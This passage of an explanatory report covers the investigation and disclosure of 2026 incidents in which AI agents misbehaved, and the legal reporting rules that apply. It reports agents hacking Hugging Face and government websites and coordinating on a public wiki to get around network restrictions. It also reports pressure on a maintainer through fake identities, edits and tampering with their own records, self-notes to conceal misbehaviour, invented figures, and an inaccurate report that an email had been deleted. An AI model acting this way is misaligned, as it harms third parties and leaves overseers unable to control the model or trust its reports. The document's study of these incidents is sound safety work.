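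Motives were harder to establish from outside. Hugging Face inferred that the attackers thought it might host the evaluation's solutions and broke in to steal them. This was a reasonable inference because the five customer datasets they opened seemed to be connected with the evaluation, but an agent that wanted to learn how the scorer worked might have opened the same datasets. If the motive tags in Wijk and colleagues' report are roughly right, most attackers were mainly interested in the scorer, so Hugging Face correctly recognised the attack as cheating but misjudged most of the agents' motives.

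Whenever the attackers sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It may have been cautious, but the commands would look the same if it was testing what its stolen credentials allowed without drawing attention. The transcripts support Carreira's reading for at least one agent, which decided on ethical grounds not to delete or reboot the company's servers.

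breached.company counts four independent accounts of the attack that agree on the forensics: those of OpenAI, Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues, and JFrog, which makes the package store software. They are not fully independent. Hugging Face took its description of how the agents left OpenAI's network from OpenAI's own statement, because that part of the attack left no trace on its servers.

### The German wiki

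collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, is based on about 18,000 posts, most of them on a 25-year-old site called DSE wiki. The researchers had no victim's logs and no help from OpenAI. The wiki's administrator had deleted many pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters. They could easily tell agents from people because the wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years.

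Outsiders can learn a lot about the task from the posts. Agents had to look up facts online in a series of rounds, usually five. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited about 43 minutes without knowing what would come next, and had only 65 seconds for a later question. Agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

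Some of this behaviour is easy to interpret without reasoning text. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. It is hard to think of a reason for that name other than to make the page last longer.

Other posts are less reliable. On 20 June, an agent described a trick for getting past OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so outsiders would need OpenAI's network logs to confirm this. The posts also don't show how many agents took part. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names, but an agent could use several names, or several agents could share one. Wijk and colleagues faced the same problem with the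 July message board and could resolve it only once they had nearly all the transcripts.

The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI came in several parts of unequal strength:

- The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. This is suggestive, but language models sometimes misstate who made them.
- About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies. The number of edits adds little, because one operator's agents would all tend to come from the same place.
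- Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' activity collapsed a day later.

Agents edited the wiki on 26 of the 30 days up to 22 June, then made no edits for the next eight days. If each day had independently kept the same chance of activity, eight days in a row without edits would happen about once in ten million times. Chance therefore does not explain the collapse, but this calculation cannot identify the cause. OpenAI may have stopped the agents after finding the wiki, as the researchers believe, or the run may have ended on schedule. OpenAI's record of when and why the run ended would distinguish between these explanations.

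Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' use of wiki sites as improvised message boards. That admission settled the main point, but what the company knew in June still matters. The wiki received visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI on 26 June, one day before staff decided that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. If the people who made that decision knew about the wiki, they had already seen another group of OpenAI's agents communicate without permission. Only internal messages could show whether they knew.

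The researchers also weren't sure whether the agents were being trained or tested, and others disagreed. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably being tested on their hacking ability. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, described models in training that were working on a web research benchmark. The difference matters because only training could have strengthened the habit. collusion.wiki's researchers acknowledge this limit and write that the agents' chains of thought would probably provide much more evidence about motives and strategy.

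Because they released their data, other people could extend the work. Within hours, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Nolan (2026) gave a lower count a day earlier in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Reuters reviewed six sets of findings and found that many relied on matching text from the wiki to identical text elsewhere.

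This method is good at finding more of what researchers already know about, but it would miss agents that used different names and phrases. It also became less reliable after 4 September, because anyone, including agents that came across the report, could then copy the published phrases. Most of the new sites had only a few posts, and Axios notes that volunteers had not traced most of them to any company.

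### Tracing agents through public web services

Transluce, a non-profit research group that later agreed to assess OpenAI's work from inside, looked for agent activity in the records of services that fetch web pages for other people. One of these services was urlquery.net, a security service that opens a submitted link and publishes a report on what happened. Agents with restricted internet access had used it to reach pages they could not open themselves.

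In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released about 30,000 scans that probably came from agents, and rated their confidence separately for each period. The evidence from 6 March onwards is stronger. On that day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate methods as each one failed. Thousands of requests from mid-April used the last of these methods, often on the same sources the wiki agents sought, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki. The evidence from November 2025 is weaker because those agents used simpler methods that leave fewer distinctive marks.

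These findings cover an earlier period than OpenAI's technical report, which begins in April. Cable and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, because the agents' methods grew more aggressive between November and June. They add that the evidence does not prove this. OpenAI could also have switched to a more capable model, set harder tasks or run more agents, which would have made rare behaviour easier to find. Outsiders would need training records to decide between these explanations.

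A week later, Transluce showed how public records can reveal an agent's task. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the requests with a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of research questions. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to pupils who reported racial harassment in 2017–18. The agents had requested the same measure for the same four states and year. Agents working on an unrelated task would be very unlikely to request this combination.

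The match identifies the task but not the operator, since any company can download the same questions. A better clue to the operator is the tag beginning with "oai" on more than 10,000 requests, 99.6% of which fitted the question. The requests also don't show what else the prompt contained. The agents disobeyed it if it told them to stop when a website refused a request, but not if it told them only to find the answer. In the 40 seconds before the hacking attempt, the agents sent a series of strange values to the site, and Cable and colleagues write that they cannot tell why without the agents' reasoning.

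The table shows how much Transluce and its volunteers established about each case. Several entries come from Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list that includes posts by volunteers.

| Target | Apparent task | Who ran the agents | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Health statistics | OpenAI | No successful hack in the public records |
| Data USA, a statistics site | University statistics | OpenAI | No successful hack in the public records |
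| University of New Mexico digital library | Data retrieval | No direct link to the known OpenAI group | No successful hack in the public records |
| US Department of Education | A DeepSearchQA question | "oai" tags point to OpenAI | Failed hacking attempt |
| Library and Archives Canada | Divorce records, 1905–1911 | Not confidently attributed | 13 of 899 requests were apparent attacks, all of which seem to have failed |
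| Five newspaper archives | Historical searches | Model and operator unknown | No attack reported |
| A recording by the pianist Erroll Garner | A question from the test Humanity's Last Exam | Model and operator unknown | No attack reported |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | Public benchmark runs | Operator not named; models were versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok | No successful bypass established |

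For the first two, Transluce used shared targets, methods and timing to connect the requests to the wiki agents. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own, so its confirmation also supports the later attributions. Without such a link, even a detailed record of behaviour can leave the operator unknown. Identifying the model may not reveal who ran it either, since anyone can run a model such as GLM-5.2 on their own computers, as Hugging Face did.

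Public traces also understate what agents achieved. On the day of the first Transluce report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues had found only a few failed attempts, though they warned that private scans might hide successful ones. The firm Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining the public records. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that the agents had reached unreleased versions of several websites, including the health institute's. As far as they know, the data the agents retrieved there was public. But records left by some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data.

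Even without OpenAI's cooperation, the Australian government's own server logs could show what left its systems, if it kept them. But to explain why an agent looking up prescription figures turned to hacking, outsiders still need the agent's prompt and reasoning.

### A tester with its own logs

An outside tester starts with much better evidence, because it writes the task and keeps the transcripts. On 28 July, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and found that an agent had tried to add malicious code to a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how the agent created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no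 evidence of real-world harm.

Unlike Hugging Face and the wiki researchers, the institute could count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because it had conducted them itself. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
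|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it seems, because the runs were not independent. If they had been, a gap this large would have arisen by chance about 2% of the time. But one Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. Repeating the test with each run's traces removed before the next begins would help.

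AISI also found that a mistake in its own prompts had led the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Someone with only the public traces would have seen an agent attacking strangers and could not have known that its instructions were faulty. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot explain every case. The prompts did not forbid social engineering or limit how agents could use the internet. AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Each of these conditions is a possible cause that AISI could vary without asking a developer for records.

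Even with all this material, AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the setting was fictional. It calls the evidence so far mixed. To test this, AISI could build harmless copies of the websites and, in half of the runs, tell the agent that the sites are real. If attacks were much rarer in those runs, the belief that it was all a simulation would look like an important cause of them.

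Even that experiment would depend on Anthropic and OpenAI, because only they can give AISI the same model versions with the same filters switched off. They also control how much raw reasoning a tester receives, and they hold the training records that might explain why Mythos 5 acted this way more often. AISI is working with both companies on the investigation and plans to have METR review it.

### Experiments with known instructions

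Researchers who design an experiment know exactly what they told the agents. If they publish the prompts and logs, other people can check their interpretation. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) published much of this material for *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. Twenty researchers then talked to the agents for two weeks, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The chat logs show what the researchers asked for as well as what the agents did.

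In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. In a short summary, this might look like an agent lying about its work. With the conversation available, readers who might still disagree would at least have the same evidence of how hard the person pressed the agent and whether it had any way of knowing that the email remained.

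In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, three agents sabotaged one another while rewriting the same program. The experiment shows how much an explanation can depend on knowing the prompts. The researchers wrote all three, so they know that nobody told the agents to compete or mentioned a rival. Giving the agents conflicting tasks without telling them about one another was enough to cause the sabotage.

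An investigator who found three agents fighting on a company's server could not assume that conflicting tasks were the cause. An operator might have told them to compete, an outsider might have planted a malicious instruction, or an automatic clean-up program might have deleted their files and led each to blame the others. If an instruction to compete starts fights as often as conflicting tasks do, the fight favours neither explanation. An experiment can show that conflicting tasks are capable of starting a fight, but the investigator needs the actual prompts to show that these agents had conflicting tasks.

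Investigators can still use experiments to learn what else to look for. If agents with conflicting tasks usually try to repair their files before retaliating, while agents told to compete attack at once, the order of events on the server would be evidence for one explanation even without the prompts. This works best when the experiment uses the same model as the incident. Outsiders could run such tests on the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not on the internal research model.

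## What access and disclosure have AI companies agreed to?

OpenAI holds the internal research model, its transcripts and its training records, so anyone who wants to study them has to ask OpenAI for access. People began asking as soon as the company admitted, on 21 July 2026, that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on their models' misbehaviour and let outside researchers work inside their companies, though on different terms.

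### What people asked for in July

Forlini (2026) collected some of the early requests in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail about the incident and about how AI companies use their own models internally. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works for another AI company, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether a top-level agent had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents had drifted from its goals. Greenblatt, who joined the outside investigation days later, posted a list of 13 points, including whether the two models had colluded.

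The security company Penligent listed eight gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed. Most concerned the break-in: which models took part, how they left OpenAI's network, how they got into Hugging Face and what they reached. Network and tool logs can show these details. Two others, what task the agents had been given and why they chose Hugging Face, require the agents' prompts and reasoning.

Schulman asked the question assuming that one agent had been in charge of the others, which was reasonable because OpenAI had so far mentioned only "a combination" of models. A transcript from one attacker would have shown how that agent justified the attack, but not that about 700 agents took part, or that OpenAI had started them separately and the coordinators had emerged among them.

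On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear, and it published one on 26 August. By then it had checked its understanding of events with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and had given the three investigators access.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

The agreement limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions, which covered what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined an attack they knew was outside their task, and how they tried to tamper with their transcripts. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so the investigators could not examine the message boards of May or the takeover of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

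The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and the original plan was a single two-day visit. METR took no fee, in line with its policy, but accepted the computing credits, worth about $400,000. That is a small sum for the organisation, which reports in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except an outline of the scope and terms of the investigators' work. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers what kind of material was missing. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

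Readers who trust the investigators' judgement can conclude from that statement that no hidden passage would overturn a finding, but they can't weigh the evidence for themselves. The limit of thirty raw quotations has a similar effect. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other passages of reasoning and marked them with curly brackets. For example, the agent that called the attack malicious and stayed away from it appears only in paraphrase, so readers can't judge from its own words how firmly it objected.

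OpenAI also commented on drafts. The investigators made corrections, and they changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics thought the terms were far too narrow. The investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how it arose, or what the same agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. They had no access to the model behind about 95% of the attackers. The dates also excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which some critics considered at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. Others would not call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite anyone next time.

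Wijk and colleagues concede part of the last point. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, they cite the two further visits, over a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually generous limits on how fast they could run their analysis. OpenAI was still investigating the incident at the time. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent for investigations of this kind.

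OpenAI named agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. On the same day, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers were mainly interested in how the scorer worked. OpenAI therefore did not use its redaction power to make the two accounts agree on this central question. Readers cannot compare the drafts, so they cannot tell whether the tone or emphasis changed.

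The complaint about scope is harder to answer because the terms provided neither training records nor reruns. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing more time and supplying more transcripts after the investigators listed the gaps in writing, but more visits on the same terms would not have settled why the model behaved this way.

### OpenAI's incident reports

On 5 September, the day after outside researchers published their findings about the German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company promised to produce, within weeks, a framework for disclosing such episodes.

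OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some of the six reports concern notes that models wrote to themselves, so behaviour can be reported even if it harms no one outside the company. The table follows the descriptions in Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

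| What the agents did | How often |
|---|---|
| An unreleased version of Astra, in training, left notes telling itself not to be subservient to people | 27 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training, left notes telling itself to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour | "Many" times |
| A model used exposed credentials to look for earnings figures, failed to find them and invented some | No figure |
| A model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | Several times, first in October 2025 |
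| Agents used OpenAI's package store as a message board | No figure |
| Agents that had instructions to use only local files exchanged them through public websites | No figure |

The evidence Forlini describes consists of short excerpts and a few counts, with no complete transcripts. The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many transcripts OpenAI searched. Twenty-seven cases would be about one in 370 if OpenAI searched 10,000 transcripts, but about one in 370,000 if it searched ten million. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, called the 27 cases relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern.

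The report on the package store shows what an excerpt can leave out when several agents are involved. One agent found that others had judged the work impossible and reasoned, "They concur impossible! That's significant evidence." How significant it was depends on how those agents had reached their view. Agreement among ten agents would mean a lot if each had tried and failed, but if nine had just repeated a note from the first, there would be only one independent opinion. The other agents' transcripts would show which had happened.

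The most useful detail in the public websites case is the instruction to use only local files, because it shows that the agents went beyond what their prompt allowed. Nobody could have worked this out from the uploaded files alone.

The framework is voluntary, and Forlini points out that OpenAI can still choose not to disclose incidents. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and notes that the industry has no explicit standards for reporting misalignment. OpenAI hopes to develop such standards with other developers, researchers and regulators.

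OpenAI is also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This may matter more than the public reports, because a company cannot disclose what its decision-makers have not heard about. For example, the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the message board.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own incidents

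Anthropic has revised its first explanation of an incident. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded at the time that these cases were closer to operational failures than misbehaviour, because Claude had written that it believed its targets were part of a simulation.

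In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion. It now thinks Claude disregarded or misread considerable evidence that the internet was real, in ways that favoured continuing the task. It also accepts that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic already had the transcripts of these three incidents in July. The difference came from reading them more closely, analysing activity inside the models, and doing reruns.

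| Model | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They made it clearer that the internet was real | Little change; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |
| An unreleased Anthropic research model | They restarted it from points in the original run | It usually continued the attack, although it had stopped the first time |

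The reruns suggest a different explanation for each model. Opus 4.7 assumed that it could attack a real company because the company shared a name with its fictional target. It responded to information about authorisation, so a clearer prompt might have prevented much of the harm. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but weakening that belief barely affected what it did, so the belief was probably not the main cause. The unreleased model stopped its attack in the original transcript when it realised that its target was real, which looks reassuring, but the reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

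Anthropic published the transcript of one of the seven runs across all the incidents, choosing the one that worried it most. In that run, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public package repository. Readers can use the transcript to check how many signs of a real internet the model encountered and how it explained them away, which they could not do with selected quotations. But to repeat the reruns, they would need the same model version without its usual safeguards.

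Anthropic also looked in training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that reward had strengthened this kind of reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause, and nobody outside the company has published a check of this part of the review.

#### A fourth incident

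The first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

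Finding all four known cases is encouraging but a weak test of the scan. A scan that caught only 70% of serious incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), assuming each was equally hard to find. Anthropic also designed the scan after learning about these cases. Another weakness is that Claude can accept false claims in the text it reads. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

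All four incidents involved agents working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to coordinate with others. That finding does not cover the Mythos 5 runs at AISI in which an agent publicly offered to work with others, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately. In October it disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, and it disconnected its internal evaluations from the live internet.

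#### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The terms are broader than OpenAI's in two ways. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. Transcripts from other periods could show whether the same models behaved this way elsewhere, which Wijk and colleagues could not establish about the July agents.

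METR's list of updates up to 5 November does not include a report on these incidents. The list is incomplete, since it also leaves out the investigation at OpenAI.

Anthropic has promised to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

### Outside researchers with standing access

An investigation that starts after an incident depends on what the company has kept and how quickly it and the investigators can agree terms. Both companies have since begun to give outsiders access in advance. They had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further, promising outside evaluators "employee-like access".

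Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this kind of access. The company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

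OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what each has agreed to do.

| Evaluator | What it sees | Who chooses the questions | Who can redact or delay | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Broad remit covering risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, but has no veto | Its own assessments |
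| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | The agreement fixes the run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay | Its own findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records | The agreement lists four claims to test | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay | Two reports |
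| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations | The agreement fixes the subject | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay | An independent assessment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | The agreement centres on helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay | Findings as the work proceeds |

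#### What the OpenAI assessors can investigate

METR's new work at OpenAI includes much of the access that the July investigation lacked. Its staff can query versions of a model from different points in a training run and search the training transcripts, so they could check whether reward made a bad behaviour more common during that run. The run is OpenAI's largest so far, but the published terms don't extend the work to the runs that produced the internal research model. The origins of the July attack may therefore remain unexamined even if the assessment goes well.

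Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Two of the four claims they will test are that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to judge how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

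Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

#### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, whose group had uncovered the German wiki, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. She argues that this access matters because employees can tell investigators what the investigators have overlooked. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

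OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

These limits could make an incident harder to explain. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers had known about a message board weeks before an attack. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions. The obvious place to look for independent proof would be internal messages, which the assessors cannot see. Anyone asking why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym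 run continue on 27 June would face the same obstacle.

#### Redaction in practice

Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from seeking a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's preset categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

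*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's first published work from its deep access to Anthropic. It covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not the break-ins. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

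For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories it had described three weeks earlier. The parties may have agreed these terms before the new arrangement began. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider's verdict on it depends heavily on judgement. Readers cannot test that judgement without seeing the evidence, a difficulty they did not have with the July investigation.

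METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and Meta have also given outsiders some access. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, both took part, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, in a study of whether AI models could start operating without permission inside the companies that built them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, every participant let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Participants also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided how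 much of it METR could publish.

The companies let METR query models and read their reasoning. This access was valuable but not enough to explain an incident, because it did not include the transcripts of agents that had misbehaved in the companies' own work. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable, and repeating it would at least show whether the companies' monitoring was improving.

xAI was not among the four companies. METR lists it, with Google DeepMind and Meta, among developers that have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how a company intends to manage severe risks. Such a policy describes plans, so it cannot help anyone reconstruct what a particular group of agents did.

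Differences in disclosure also distort comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic may have more entries because it published more, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A company that published nothing would have no entries under its name. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

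## What incident data does the law require companies to hand over?

The law required companies to disclose very little about the July attack, so almost everything the public knows about it came from companies that chose to disclose it. California has required reports of some AI incidents since January 2026, New York will do so from January 2027, and the EU has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models. All three focus on serious harm. California's emergency services office concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. None of the three laws requires a company's first report to include agents' transcripts.

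| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
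| Contents | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Events, harm, the model's role and the company's response, then a root cause analysis |
| Made public | Anonymised yearly summary | Yearly reports from the new office | Nothing automatically |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

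### What counts as an incident in California

California's law is usually known as SB 53, after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reward training counts towards that total, so a model can qualify while its training is still under way. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

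- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

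A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The July attack matches the second and third kinds, but nobody has reported injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

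The remaining category is deception. Within days of OpenAI's first statement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked whether the attack met each part of it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have used deception, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They considered the link to catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish. The attack showed that agents could hack a company without human direction, but most improvements in AI capability also increase the potential for serious harm, and the actual damage was far from a catastrophe.

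The evidence on deception became much stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported the falsified tool results. These were only crude tests, but the law doesn't require the deception to succeed. A company could still argue that the intended target of the deception was a scorer, which grades an evaluation and isn't part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". That argument is weaker for the agents that reasoned about getting past OpenAI's automated security checks.

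The state took its position on 10 August, 16 days before the reports by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues made this evidence public. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that day that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it leaves open whether falsified transcripts could bring this incident within the law.

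SB 53 covers internal testing and training, with an exception only for deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Mission Local describes the exception too broadly, as covering any incident in an evaluation. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exception probably would not apply to agents that tampered with their transcripts.

### Would the message board have been reportable?

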